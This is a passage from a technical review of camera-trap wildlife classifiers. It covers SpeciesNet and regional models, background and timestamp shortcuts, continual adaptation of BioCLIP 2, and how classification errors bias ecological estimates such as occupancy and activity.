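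SpeciesNet gives a broader answer for most of the rest. According to a copy of Google's documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *SpeciesNet* page, in the standard version MegaDetector finds the animals, and the classifier scores the possible labels for the box with the highest confidence. If no species scores high enough, the software moves up to a genus, family or larger group. Suppose the classifier gives 40 percent to buffalo, 30 percent to eland and 20 percent to kudu. No single score is high enough, but all three species belong to the same family, so the software can add the scores and answer "bovidae family" with 90 percent confidence.

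The software can also filter answers by country or, in the United States, by state. If the most likely species isn't on the list for that area, it gives a broader group that is. Without the filter, it might label an animal in England a kangaroo. The system discards most of the scenery but can still use location, which the user enters as data. Picek and colleagues found that supplying location as data worked better for lynx than estimating it from the background. But an escaped or newly arrived species may get only a broad label, even though it may be the animal a project most wants to know about.

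### Tests in Africa and Britain

In November 2026, Fergus compared SpeciesNet with a regional system, DeepFaune-SSA, on 31,131 pictures from Kenyan savanna, Namibian desert and Malawian woodland. DeepFaune-SSA combines an unchanged MegaDetector 6 with a classifier for 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal. He fine-tuned the classifier on 52,292 pictures, none of them from the three test projects. He also tested two single-stage detectors, which find and name animals in one step and were trained on the same regional pictures.

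| Model | Animal found | Correct species | Correct when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4% | 90.1% | 92% |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% | 54% |
| YOLOv10x, single-stage | 76.6% | 55.6% | 72% |
| YOLO26x, single-stage | 75.5% | 54.7% | 72% |

SpeciesNet's main problem was that it often failed to name a species. It named one for only 57 percent of the pictures, compared with 83 percent in Google's test. When it did name one, it was correct 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as in Google's test. For another 32 percent of the pictures, it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. In 8 percent, the broader label was wrong. For example, it assigned some African antelopes to the deer family, even with the filter set to the right country.

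Broad labels are a fairly safe kind of failure in a survey, because a person can review every image labelled "bovidae family". They are much less useful for alerting rangers to a particular species, so Fergus counted them as errors. His group built the other three models in the comparison, and SpeciesNet would have scored higher under a different scoring rule.

These results also do not show that unfamiliar scenery caused SpeciesNet's difficulty. Fergus used at most 1,000 pictures of each species from each dataset, which gives rare species a larger share than in an ordinary collection. He also did not check whether SpeciesNet had trained on any of the test pictures, which would make its score too high.

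The single-stage detectors missed about a quarter of the animals, so the ability to find animals doesn't automatically transfer well. Fergus attributes these detectors' lower scores to the single-stage design because they were trained on the same regional pictures as DeepFaune-SSA. But DeepFaune-SSA also benefited from MegaDetector's millions of training pictures and from a classifier that started from DINOv3, a large pre-trained image model. Some of the misses may also be failures to identify the species. A detector that scores each species separately may clearly distinguish an animal from the background but give hyena and jackal 0.2 each, in which case it would report nothing with a cutoff of 0.25.

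DeepFaune-SSA's own results show that testing on withheld cameras may not be enough to predict how well a model will do in new projects. Fergus divided its training collection by site, and the classifier's macro F1 was 0.991 on crops from withheld sites within the original projects. On the three new projects, the full system scored 0.902. The second score also includes pictures where the detector missed the animal, but these were only 1.6 percent of the total.

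In Britain, *Standing on Open Shoulders* tested similar models on 20,212 pictures from a citizen-science project. SpeciesNet gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty picture, 59.0 percent of the time. Its score rose to 73.4 percent when broader labels also counted, such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel. Under that rule, the European DeepFaune model scored 91.4 percent, and a version that Fergus had fine-tuned on British pictures scored 88.8 percent. Fine-tuning therefore added more specific labels without making the model better at recognizing the broader groups. (The new labels didn't always help. The test set had three pictures of red squirrels, and no model identified any of them as red.)

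The fine-tuning needed few pictures. Training on 4,270 crops, about 150 for each label, gave 88.7 percent accuracy on the British test, compared with 87.9 percent for 42,719 crops. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that using ten times as many pictures from the same collection helped. Beery and colleagues had estimated in 2018 that a model needed thousands of examples of a species to recognize it well at new cameras. The British classifier started from a model already trained on European wildlife, so it had much less to learn.

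### Missed animals and false alarms

If the detector misses an animal, the classifier has no crop to identify. *Standing on Open Shoulders* reports that the fine-tuned system gave no animal label to 111 of the British pictures that contained animals. In 95 of these, MegaDetector had found nothing above the cutoff, even though some of the animals were clearly visible. These were only about 0.5 percent of the animal pictures, but the rate varies between collections. In *An Ecologist‐Friendly R Workflow for Expediting Species‐Level Classification of Camera Trap Images*, MegaDetector missed the subject in 6.9 percent of 21,861 labelled pictures from Italy. Microsoft warns that the detector has trouble with small animals, reptiles and unusual camera angles, and advises projects with such pictures to label a small sample and measure how many animals the detector misses.

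One remedy is to run a second classifier on the whole picture whenever the detector finds nothing. In a test by Vyskočil and Picek, this gave 67 to 68 percent accuracy, compared with 49 to 50 percent when they assumed such pictures were empty. But the second classifier relies on the whole scene, so for the animals that are hardest to detect, it brings back the background cues that cropping was meant to remove.

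Lowering the detector's cutoff finds more animals but also produces more false alarms, a trade-off that Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images*, describe as a common difficulty for MegaDetector's users. In the British test, the fine-tuned system reported an animal in 848 of 2,857 empty pictures, or 30 percent, most often a cat. SpeciesNet did so in only 7 percent. Its classifier can answer "blank", whereas the fine-tuned one had to choose an animal for every crop. When Fergus replaced that classifier with a newer one, the same 848 pictures still got animal labels. (At least five of the 48 he checked did contain an animal that the reference labels had missed.)

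Raising the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.50, along with a small change to the classifier's own cutoff, reduced these false alarms but lowered average recall across species from 0.87 to 0.81. An object like the Texas fountain could cause the same problem in a two-step system. If the detector boxed it, a classifier with no "blank" label would have to label it as an animal.

### Cues that remain in the crop

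Crops often still contain a lot of background. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus widened each box on every side by 20 percent of its longer dimension, then expanded it to a square. A box twice as wide as it is tall fills only about a quarter of the resulting crop, unless the edge of the image limits the expansion. The rest of the crop is background, and so are the corners of the box. The extra space helps avoid cutting off a tail or an ear, but it also leaves room for a recognizable rock or tree trunk.

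Mesnage and colleagues note that cropping does not solve this problem, and tried pasting cut-out Serengeti animals onto other backgrounds instead. Adding 500 of these composites per species to 500 real pictures raised a detector's mean average precision at withheld locations by 1.6 points, a relative gain of about 8 percent. The backgrounds came from the test locations, so the method requires empty pictures from each new site. Adding the composites also doubled the number of training pictures, which could explain some of the gain. The detector did substantially worse on eight kinds of animal, including elephants.

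Neither cropping nor erasing the background removes cues from the animal's own pixels. Suppose one camera uses infrared at night and photographs mostly hyenas, while another uses a white flash and photographs mostly jackals. A classifier can learn that grey, grainy fur means "hyena", and that rule will fail at a new infrared camera that photographs mostly jackals. Blur, colour tint and image compression can provide similar cues. Such cues may partly explain why accuracy fell between regions on SatoyamaCT's cropped Japanese pictures. A project could check for them by erasing everything but the animal and training a model to identify the camera. It should compare animals of the same species, because otherwise the model could guess the camera from the species.

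## Dates, seasons and the same camera months later

A classifier can learn when a camera took a picture as well as where. It can get the time from text printed on the picture, data that researchers supply with the picture, or seasonal changes in the scene.

### Dates printed on the picture

Many camera traps print a strip along the edge of each picture with the date and time, and some add the temperature or the camera's name. *CamAgent* (2026) describes an AI system for analysing camera-trap data that uses text recognition to read the time from the picture. A classifier trained on whole pictures might learn to use the strip too. If elk passed a camera only on 14 and 15 October, a random split would put pictures from both days in the training and test sets, and the date would predict "elk" very well in the test but be useless for pictures taken in November.

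A camera-trap classifier could plausibly learn to use the time stamp in its images as a shortcut, but no published study appears to have documented this. The closest case comes from fisheries research. In *Automatic evaluation of herding behavior in towed fishing gear*, Guðfinnsson, Vilhjálmsson and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge from one-second underwater clips whether a fish in front of a trawl reacted to laser light. Each frame had a time stamp in the top left corner. When the networks were trained on uncropped frames, Grad-CAM heatmaps strongly highlighted the stamp, mostly the day and the minute. Those digits would make a useful shortcut because the 624 clips came from only two hauls on separate days, about two hours of video in all. The day therefore identifies the haul, and the minute narrows down the moment within it.

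This evidence has the usual weaknesses of heat maps, and the team doesn't report how accuracy changed without the stamp. The team cropped the stamp out for its main models, which were right 54 to 63 percent of the time on three classes. Cropping may not have removed every clue to the time, because operators could turn the camera during a haul, which moved the laser lines within the frame. The main models' heat maps were hottest around the lasers, even in clips where a fish was clearly visible elsewhere.

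A typical camera-trap classifier may be unable to read the strip. Shrinking a picture from 2,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces a digit 40 pixels tall to about 4 pixels, probably too few to tell a 3 from an 8. The strip's colour and layout would remain visible, though, and can reveal the make of camera. A project could test whether the classifier uses the digits or the strip's colour and layout by swapping strips between pictures and counting how many labels change. This is easier than erasing a fountain from a picture, because the strip is always in the same place.

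Removing the strip before training is even easier. In *Metadata augmented deep neural networks for wild animal classification*, Tøn, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cropped the information bands from the top and bottom of 170,000 Norwegian pictures, although they describe this as ordinary image processing, not as a precaution.

### Date, temperature and location as inputs

Tøn and colleagues then gave their network, a modified ResNet-50, much of the same information as numbers, including the date, hour, temperature and location. They report 98.9 percent accuracy across 13 kinds of animal, compared with 98.3 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. On a test set of about 17,000 pictures, that is roughly 100 fewer mistakes. They describe the improvement as a rise from 98.4 percent, but that figure comes from a different network, InceptionV3.

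Most of the extra data also came from the pictures themselves. By the paper's counts, the network received 538 additional numbers for each picture, of which 67 were for the date and hour and four for the location and temperature. The other 467 came from an existing scene-recognition model that rated each picture for features such as trees, clouds and mountains. Tøn and colleagues wanted the network to use the habitat, for instance to favour goats over deer in the mountains. Because the network also received these scene ratings, their result doesn't isolate the value of time, temperature and place.

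They used 90 percent of the pictures for training and 10 percent for testing, and don't mention withholding any cameras. The locations are accurate to about a kilometre, which may be enough to identify a camera, and the month, day and hour could narrow a picture down to a single visit. If a roe deer triggered a camera several times between six and seven on the morning of 3 May, some of those pictures would probably be in the training set and others in the test set, all with the same location, date and hour. The network could get the test pictures right by memorizing the visit. At a new camera, the training set would contain no pictures from the same visit, so the 0.6 points are weak evidence of what the extra data would add there.

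A smaller network that received only the additional numbers, which still included the descriptions of the scene, could tell sheep from wolves 98.9 percent of the time. That was the highest accuracy for any pair among nine kinds of animal. The highest for any set of four was 74.6 percent.

*Improved Wildlife Recognition through Fusing Camera Trap Images and Temporal Metadata* (2024) isolates the effect of time better. The researchers used 9,859 pictures of 15 species from Camdeboo National Park in South Africa. They converted the day of the year, d, into two numbers, sin(2πd/365) and cos(2πd/365), so that 31 December and 1 January are close together. They encoded the time of day the same way. Giving the model these numbers along with the images raised accuracy by 0.44 percentage points, or about 11 pictures in a test set of 2,462.

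This test also used a random split, and the pictures run only from July 2018 to February 2019. Kudu were most common in August and blesbok in October, but one August is not enough to show whether kudu come every year or a herd happened to pass through. The researchers took the dates and times printed at the bottom of each picture and don't report removing them, so the pictures given to the network without time data may still have shown them.

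Time of day can be legitimate evidence, as trees can be for climbing in the chimpanzee videos, because many species are active at similar hours wherever they live. A model can also use time without being given the date. In *Paying Attention to Other Animal Detections Improves Camera Trap Classification Models*, Dussert, Dray and colleagues (2026) let a classifier compare each animal with others detected in the same sequence of pictures.

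Researchers who want to supply such data without identifying the site can leave out the most specific items. *Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age* describes a 2026 classifier of freshwater snails. The researchers first checked their data for spurious correlations, then removed the exact coordinates, temperature, elevation and rainfall because these could identify a collection site. They kept the country and habitat type. Temperature and elevation together can nearly pinpoint a site, even though either may look harmless alone.

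### Seasons in the training pictures

Snow, leaves and the angle of the light also reveal the time of year, and cropping the picture's edges won't remove them. One precaution is to train on more than one season, and *An approach to rapid processing of camera trap images*, a 2021 study from South Carolina, used pictures from both winter and summer for this reason. The researchers set aside 10 percent of the same collection for testing, so the test could not measure how well the model would do in spring or the following winter.

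*The successes and pitfalls* found that a network was more successful at higher temperatures in the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone. Warm weather coincides with longer days, more leaves and different animals, so the association doesn't show that temperature was the cause.

Measuring the effect of time requires a test on later pictures, which many projects need anyway because they keep cameras running for years. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, StreamTrap, built from 546 cameras in 17 datasets. Each camera had more than 1,000 usable pictures spanning at least six months. The researchers divided each camera's pictures into 30-day intervals, merging any that had fewer than 200 pictures. At each step, a model can train on the labelled pictures from all the intervals so far and is then tested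 on pictures from the next one.

The score is per-species accuracy, averaged over species and then over intervals. All the pictures are MegaDetector crops, with boxes enlarged by 50 percent to keep some of the surroundings. If the 50 percent applies to both width and height, about 56 percent of each crop lies outside the original box.

### BioCLIP 2 without local training

Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, a model trained to match pictures of living things with their names. Its zero-shot score was above 90 percent at 161 of the 546 cameras and between 50 and 80 percent at another 162.

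These scores depend on the generous assumption that the project already knows which species to expect at each camera. When the model had to choose from all 1,096 labels in the benchmark instead, its average at ten random cameras fell from 82.5 to 37.8 percent. A regional species list would probably give a result in between.

BioCLIP 2 may also have trained on pictures from some of these cameras. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that the training data included camera-trap pictures, although the researchers left out any record with more than 15 images. How much these pictures overlap with StreamTrap is unclear.

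### Why updating made the model worse

Training a model further on labelled pictures from a camera, the obvious remedy when it does poorly there, can lower its score on later pictures. Jeon and colleagues tested this at 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot scores. Ordinary training on all the pictures so far lowered the average score on the next interval from 75.8 to 53.2 percent, and lowered the score at every camera.

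They did much better with a recipe that combines two existing methods. One is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a grid of weights W, the updated grid is W + BA, where B has few columns and A has equally few rows. If that number is 8, as in StreamTrap, and W is 1,000 by 1,000, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Training on a few hundred pictures is then less likely to damage what the model has already learned.

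Balanced softmax changes the loss function to allow for uneven numbers of pictures. If s is the network's score for a species, n is that species' number of training pictures, and y is the correct species, the loss is

−log(n_y exp(s_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(s_c))

In the earlier example of camera A, coyotes outnumbered deer nine to one, but deer were three times as likely to produce a particular murky picture. Ordinary training teaches the network to favour "coyote" by three to one for that picture. With balanced softmax, the counts supply the nine-to-one ratio during training, so the network's own scores learn to favour "deer" by three to one. The software leaves out the counts when it labels new pictures, so it would label this one "deer".

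That answer is better if the next month brings equal numbers of each species, but worse if coyotes still dominate. StreamTrap's test sets are built with equal numbers of each species, so this correction raises benchmark scores. It might help less in a project where the total number of correct labels matters most.

| Model | 20 chosen cameras | 10 random cameras | 10 random, all 1,096 labels | 10 random, rare species added |
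|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.8% | 82.5% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary training, past intervals | 53.2% | — | — | — |
| Recipe, past intervals | 82.2% | 83.7% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
| Recipe, all intervals | 90.4% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 66.8% |

The recipe raised the average at the 20 chosen cameras to 82.2 percent. Jeon and colleagues write that it consistently beat zero-shot at these cameras, but in their table it did worse at five of them, including four of the six where zero-shot had done best. It gained an average of 16 points at the eight cameras where zero-shot had done worst, but only 1.2 points at the ten random cameras, where zero-shot did better to begin with.

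LoRA and balanced softmax both seem necessary for the improvement. When the researchers trained on pictures from every interval at 20 cameras, ordinary training scored 85.9 percent, LoRA alone 86.0 and balanced softmax alone 85.1. Using both together scored 90.3.

The last column of the table shows a risk for studies of rare animals. The main tests leave out species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval. When Jeon and colleagues added these species to the test, the score of the model trained on every interval fell from 88.3 to 66.8 percent, below the zero-shot score. They suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the common species.

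### Changing backgrounds or scarce data

Jeon and colleagues name two causes for the failure of ordinary training. One is that the data are scarce and uneven, and the other is that both the species and the backgrounds change from one interval to the next. They measure the change in species with an index they call temporal class distribution shift. If p_c,j is the share of pictures in interval j that show species c, and there are n intervals, then

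index = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_j Σ_c |p_c,j − p_c,j+1|

If a camera goes from 80 percent deer and 20 percent foxes to 50 percent of each, both shares change by 0.3, so the index for that step is 0.6. The index reaches its maximum of 2 when the two intervals have no species in common. The paper gives examples of a stable camera, with an index of 0.12, and a changeable one, with 0.77.

The index can miss slow changes. If the share of deer falls from 90 to 10 percent in eight equal steps while foxes replace them, the index is only 0.2, although comparing the first interval with the last would give 1.6. The paper also shows pictures of changes in the background, such as vegetation, light and weather, but has no equivalent measure for them.

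To see how much of the problem came from change over time, the researchers trained models on pictures from every interval, including those used for testing. The training data covered the test seasons and species, yet with ordinary training the models still did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of the 546 cameras. Changes between intervals can't easily explain that. Scarce and uneven data are a more likely reason, since the two most common species supplied an average of 71 percent of a camera's pictures, while the two rarest supplied only about 49 pictures. Switching to the recipe reduced the number of cameras where the models did worse to 72 without any new pictures, which also points to the training method as the cause rather than changes in the scenery.

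At the 20 chosen cameras, the model trained with the recipe scored 82.2 percent when its training data covered only past intervals and 90.4 percent when the data covered all intervals. Jeon and colleagues attribute this 8.2-point gap mainly to changes between intervals. But a changing background is only one of several possible reasons, since the second model also trained on more pictures and on species that may have been absent from the first model's training data.

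One of their later experiments suggests that missing species matter a good deal. At 50 other cameras, training on past intervals scored 79.8 percent and training on all of them scored 87.0. The researchers then raised the first model's scores for species that were absent or scarce in its training pictures, adding the same constant to each. This brought it up to 83.7 percent, more than half of the way. The adjustment doesn't change how the network processes the background, so much of the gap probably came from the model being too reluctant to name species it had seldom trained on. (They chose the constant using the future test pictures, so a working project would recover less.)

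Some evidence also suggests that appearance matters. Of the 72 cameras where the recipe scored below zero-shot despite training on every interval, six had a gap of more than 10 points. The researchers traced these gaps to large differences between the training and test pictures, such as mostly daytime pictures in one set and mostly night-time pictures in the other. Animals look different at night, as do their surroundings, so even these cameras don't isolate the effect of the background.

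A better experiment would train one model on pictures from the months just before the test and another on pictures from the test month, with the same number of pictures of each species. Neither the amount of data nor the species mix could then explain a difference in their results. Repeating the comparison with the background erased from the crops would help separate changes in the scene from changes in the animals, such as winter coats.

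### Predicting success at a new camera

Knowing in advance whether BioCLIP 2 will work at a new camera would save a project a lot of labelling. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict this from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer. They averaged confidence over each camera's pictures and compared it with the camera's zero-shot score. The two were moderately correlated, but many cameras were far from the trend.

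Some of that correlation may come from the length of each camera's species list rather than from how well the model recognizes the animals. If a camera has only two species on its list, the top answer always has a probability of at least 50 percent, and a random guess is right half the time. With ten species, both figures fall to 10 percent. Cameras with short lists will therefore tend to have higher confidence and higher scores, even if the model recognizes animals equally well everywhere. Comparing only cameras with equally long lists would remove this effect.

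Confidence is also a poor way to detect a background cue. A classifier that has learned "A means coyote" will be confident at any camera that looks like A, whatever animals live there. Labelling a random sample of pictures is more reliable. With 100 independent pictures and a true accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 161 best cameras from most of the weak ones. But a rare species may not appear in such a sample at all.

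### Deciding when to update

Updating doesn't always help, even with the recipe. At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, Jeon and colleagues stopped the updates at different points and tested the models on the remaining intervals. The original model averaged 76.2 percent. The updated models averaged 73.1 percent after updates on the first quarter of the intervals and 82.7 percent after three quarters. These figures come from different sets of later intervals, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that updating a model on a few months of local pictures can make it perform worse than leaving it unchanged.

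The researchers also tested two simple rules for deciding, at each interval, whether to label the new pictures and update the model. One rule updated the model when its confidence was low, and the other when the new pictures' features were far from those of the labelled ones. On a set of decisions in which updating was right half the time, each rule made the right choice in only 47 to 48 percent of cases, about the same as chance.

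Models scored more than 20 percentage points lower when the wrong choice was made about whether to update them. Where updating was the right choice, models that updated scored 89.6 percent and those that didn't scored 64.6 percent. Where it was the wrong choice, models that updated scored 65.3 percent and those that didn't scored 86.2 percent. Part of this difference is luck, because the researchers defined the right choice as whichever model scored higher on the next interval's test pictures. If two models are equally good, one will still score higher by chance, and no rule could predict which.

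Neither rule measures how much an update helps, and neither does the Texas retraining index in *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*. Updating the model on unfamiliar pictures can even make it worse if the pictures include only a few animals. A project could instead label a small share of the pictures from each new interval, update the model on half of them, and compare the old and new versions on the other half. That still wouldn't show which version will do better next month, when the season and the animals may have changed again.

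## When classifier errors reach ecological estimates

Ecologists mainly use image labels to estimate which species live in an area, where each one lives and when it is active. A classifier's accuracy does not reliably show how much its errors will distort these estimates. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* states that some analyses need higher accuracy than the 97 percent achieved by combining volunteers' answers.

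### Richness, activity and occupancy

Species richness is the number of species recorded at a camera. Each species counts once, so a classifier can miss nine out of ten leopard pictures and still give the correct richness, but a single false "leopard" label can add a species that isn't there. Daily activity is the spread of a species' pictures over 24 hours. Estimating this spread requires many pictures, and a classifier that misses animals mostly at night will make a species look more active by day than it is.

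Occupancy is the share of sites that a species uses. Because a camera can miss an animal that lives nearby, ecologists divide a survey into periods, such as weeks, and estimate two probabilities: ψ, that the species uses a site, and p, that a camera at such a site records it in any one period. Over J periods, the chance of recording it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^J

If a camera has a 30 percent chance each week of recording a species that uses its site (p = 0.3), it has an 83 percent chance of recording the species at least once in five weeks. So if cameras recorded the species at 50 of 100 sites, it probably uses about 60. To estimate a species' preferences, ecologists usually let ψ, the probability that the species uses a site, vary with habitat or distance to a road.

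Classical occupancy models correct only for missed animals. Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* that these models do not allow for false detections, so one false label is enough to make a site count as occupied.

### A false habitat preference

Suppose 20 cameras in forest and 20 beside streams take 10,000 pictures in total. A small cat uses eight sites in each habitat, and the cameras record it at all 16. The classifier makes ten mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. All ten are false "cat" labels at sites the cat doesn't use.

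| Where the ten false labels fall | Forest cameras with "cat" | Stream cameras with "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| No false labels | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Five cameras in each habitat | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Ten stream cameras | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| One stream camera | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Spreading the errors evenly makes the cat look too common but doesn't make it appear to prefer one habitat. If the errors fall at ten stream cameras, perhaps because the classifier has learned to associate cats with wet rocks, the cat appears to use 90 percent of stream sites and 40 percent of forest sites. An occupancy model, which corrects for missed animals, can make this worse. If real cats appear in four of the five weeks and each false label in only one, a model fitted to the stream cameras alone will estimate that cats use 95 percent of stream sites, because the single detections make cats seem easier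 to miss. Ten false labels at one camera barely change the occupancy estimate, though they could distort the cat's apparent activity pattern.

Evenly spread errors can also hide a real preference. Suppose cats used 16 of 20 forest sites and 4 of 20 stream sites. If false labels appeared at half of the sites without cats, the counts would rise to 18 and 12, and the difference would shrink from 60 percentage points to 30.

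Scienceline describes a similar problem with sound recordings, in which an algorithm mistook running water for stitchbirds and would have led conservationists to set up a sanctuary in a place with very few birds. The ecologists in Borneo worried about the same problem with missed animals, which would make a population appear to decline after logging when it hadn't.

### New cameras in Gabon

Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, tested all three estimates at new sites. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 347,000 pictures from Gabon, Cameroon and the Republic of Congo to recognize 26 species or groups of forest mammals and birds. They tested it on 23,868 pictures from 227 other camera stations in Gabon, which used different camera models. The network labelled 77.6 percent of these pictures correctly.

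Despite this modest accuracy, species richness estimated from the classifier's labels matched estimates from an expert's labels fairly closely (R² = 0.80). The classifier's count rose by 0.93 species for each additional species in the expert's count. Discarding labels with a confidence below 90 percent raised R² to 0.85 but lowered this slope to 0.75, because it removed real species along with false ones.

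The team found no significant difference in daily activity for any of four species after discarding labels below 70 percent confidence, which removed about a quarter of the pictures. But they compared only the share of the day that each species was active, so they could have missed differences in the hours when activity peaked.

Occupancy was less reliable. The table compares the classifier's scores with the agreement between occupancy estimates.

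| Species | Precision, 70% cutoff | Recall, 70% cutoff | F1, 70% cutoff | Occupancy R², 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 92.8% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 0.91 |
| Forest elephant | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 0.82 |
| Golden cat | 96.0% | 78.0% | 86.1% | 0.82 |
| Chimpanzee | 83.5% | 88.4% | 85.9% | 0.096 |

The classifier's F1 was almost the same for golden cats and chimpanzees, yet occupancy estimates based on its labels agreed well with those based on the expert's labels for golden cats and hardly at all for chimpanzees. Whytock and colleagues suggest that the classifier often missed chimpanzees, and cite its low precision. But low precision means that many of its "chimpanzee" labels were false, and it missed golden cats more often. Discarding pictures probably contributed to the disagreement, since agreement was much stronger when the team limited the expert's labels to the pictures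 they had kept. But it can't fully explain the disagreement, because the chimpanzee estimates disagreed at every cutoff.

Raising the cutoff greatly improved the elephant estimates, but this doesn't always work. Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues (2023) studied jackrabbits, kit foxes and pronghorns in the western United States in *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring*. Their classifiers had high overall accuracy but gave wrong occupancy estimates, and a 95 percent cutoff did not consistently help. A cutoff can also discard every picture from a site, as Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*. It also introduces bias if low confidence is related to what the ecologist is measuring. For example, if the classifier is less confident in open scrub, a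 cutoff will discard more of the animal pictures taken there.

### Degraded training data in Kenya and Nepal

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, made classifiers worse on purpose to find out when the ecological estimates would fail. They used 82,300 labelled pictures from 176 cameras in Kenya's Maasai Mara and 40,308 from 148 cameras in and around Bardia National Park in Nepal. They gave 1 to 50 percent of the training pictures wrong labels, mostly of species that people often confuse, and separately cut the training set to as little as 1 percent of its size. They discarded any classifier label with less than 70 percent confidence and compared the resulting estimates with those from expert labels.

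| Estimate | Wrong training labels | Smaller training set |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | Held up to 10%, then too low | Held at half size; too low at 25% in Nepal and 10% in Kenya |
| Effect of people on occupancy | Held up to 10% for zebra and elephant; unreliable for several other species | Held at 10% for zebra and elephant; unreliable for several other species |
| Daily activity | Held up to 10% | Held at half size |

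These percentages are the share of wrong labels in the training data, not the classifiers' error rates. The results above 10 percent look better than they were because the classifiers became less confident as wrong labels increased, so the confidence cutoff removed more pictures and some rare species dropped out of the comparison.

The number of training pictures doesn't fully explain how well the classifiers did on each species. They recovered the elephants' tendency to avoid buildings and farms with 549 training pictures but missed the same tendency in eland with 407. Resemblance to another species also mattered. In the classifiers' labels, Grant's gazelle often appeared to prefer sites near people, although the expert labels gave little evidence of this. Thomson's gazelle, which looks similar and had ten times as many training pictures, did show that preference, so the classifiers had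 probably confused the two.

In Nepal, the expert labels showed that sambar, a large deer, used the national park more than the land outside it. This difference did not appear in the standard classifier's labels, but it did appear in those of some degraded classifiers. Bevan and colleagues found that these degraded classifiers were labelling a wider range of other species as sambar, so false positives had probably produced the right answer by accident. A final estimate that matches the expert's is therefore not enough to show that a classifier identified the species correctly.

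Across the classifiers trained with wrong labels, classification error did not correlate with error in the estimated occupancy effects. It was more strongly related to errors in estimates of daily activity, which depend on many pictures instead of one per period.

These results apply only to cameras already represented in the training data, because Bevan and colleagues split the images by date. They acknowledge that smaller training sets could do more harm at new sites, so the 10 percent figure is not a safe limit for a project that plans to use its classifier there.

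### Errors that appeared in use

*The successes and pitfalls* describes a detector that had 81 percent accuracy and 98 percent precision in its original tests in the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone. The researchers then used it on 9,576 more pictures, which contained 114 visits by 182 animals. It counted 232 animals, 27 percent too many, and got both the species and the number right in only 51 percent of visits, which is a stricter standard than the original accuracy. It reported 128 red deer when there were 93, but three foxes when there were seven, so scaling every count down to correct the total would have made the fox count worse. Five of the 12 locations had also supplied training pictures from another period, so new scenery can't explain all of the errors.

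In *Towards an efficient smart camera trap for wildlife monitoring*, Velasco-Montero, Fernández-Berni and colleagues describe a camera that classifies its own pictures and alerts park staff to animals, which they tested in Sierra de Aracena, Spain. The classifier's precision was 0.96 on validation pictures but 0.19 at a new location, where they labelled more than 10,000 pictures from about 26 hours of operation. Many of the false alarms came from changes in the vegetation, including a fallen leaf that appeared in many frames.

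Precision fell partly because only 13 percent of the field pictures showed an animal, all of them feral cats. But based on the published scores, the classifier's false-alarm rate on empty pictures also rose, from about 4 percent in validation to about 52 percent in the field. At the validation rate, precision in the field would have been roughly 0.7. MegaDetector did somewhat better than the classifier, with a precision of 0.28. Retraining the classifier on cats pasted into backgrounds from the site raised its precision to 0.53 but lowered its recall from 0.81 to 0.46.

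### Rabbits and hares in Doñana

In Doñana National Park, Spain, classifier errors greatly inflated occupancy estimates for rabbits and hares. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels with those from volunteers, DeepFaune and the team's own classifier. By the expert labels, rabbits and hares used about 24 percent of the area. The estimate was 55 percent with the team's classifier, 76 percent with DeepFaune and 17 percent with the volunteers' labels. Rabbits are the main prey of the endangered Iberian lynx and have declined sharply, so a manager relying on DeepFaune's labels could badly overestimate how much of the park has food for lynx. For deer, which were nearly everywhere, all the methods agreed with the experts.

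As in the earlier ocelot example, false labels can outnumber real detections of a rare animal. Only 439 of the 51,588 test pictures showed rabbits or hares, so mislabelling 1 percent of the others as rabbits or hares would produce more false detections than real ones.

Santoro and colleagues also simulated surveys with different error rates. By their coefficients, raising precision by about 15 percentage points reduced the error in occupancy estimates by roughly 46 percent, while the same rise in recall reduced it by only 3 percent. This makes sense because occupancy models already correct for missed animals. But the simulation placed its errors at random, so it doesn't cover errors that cluster in one habitat.

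Other results are more encouraging. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) summarizes a comparison at three study sites, where a general classifier's labels and expert labels produced similar distribution models for most mammals. *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference* (2021) found the same for lynx and their prey in eastern France, although its classifier was only average. Together with the results from Gabon, these studies suggest that fully automatic estimates can work for many species, but that researchers can't tell which ones from the classifier's accuracy alone.

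### When an average hides a bad site

Overall accuracy weights every picture equally, while occupancy estimates weight every camera roughly equally. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 98 percent of 9,000 pictures from 30 forest cameras, but only half of 200 pictures from ten stream cameras. Its overall accuracy is 97 percent, even though its labels are unreliable at a quarter of the sites. Averaging accuracy across cameras gives 86 percent, which suggests a problem but doesn't show which sites are affected.

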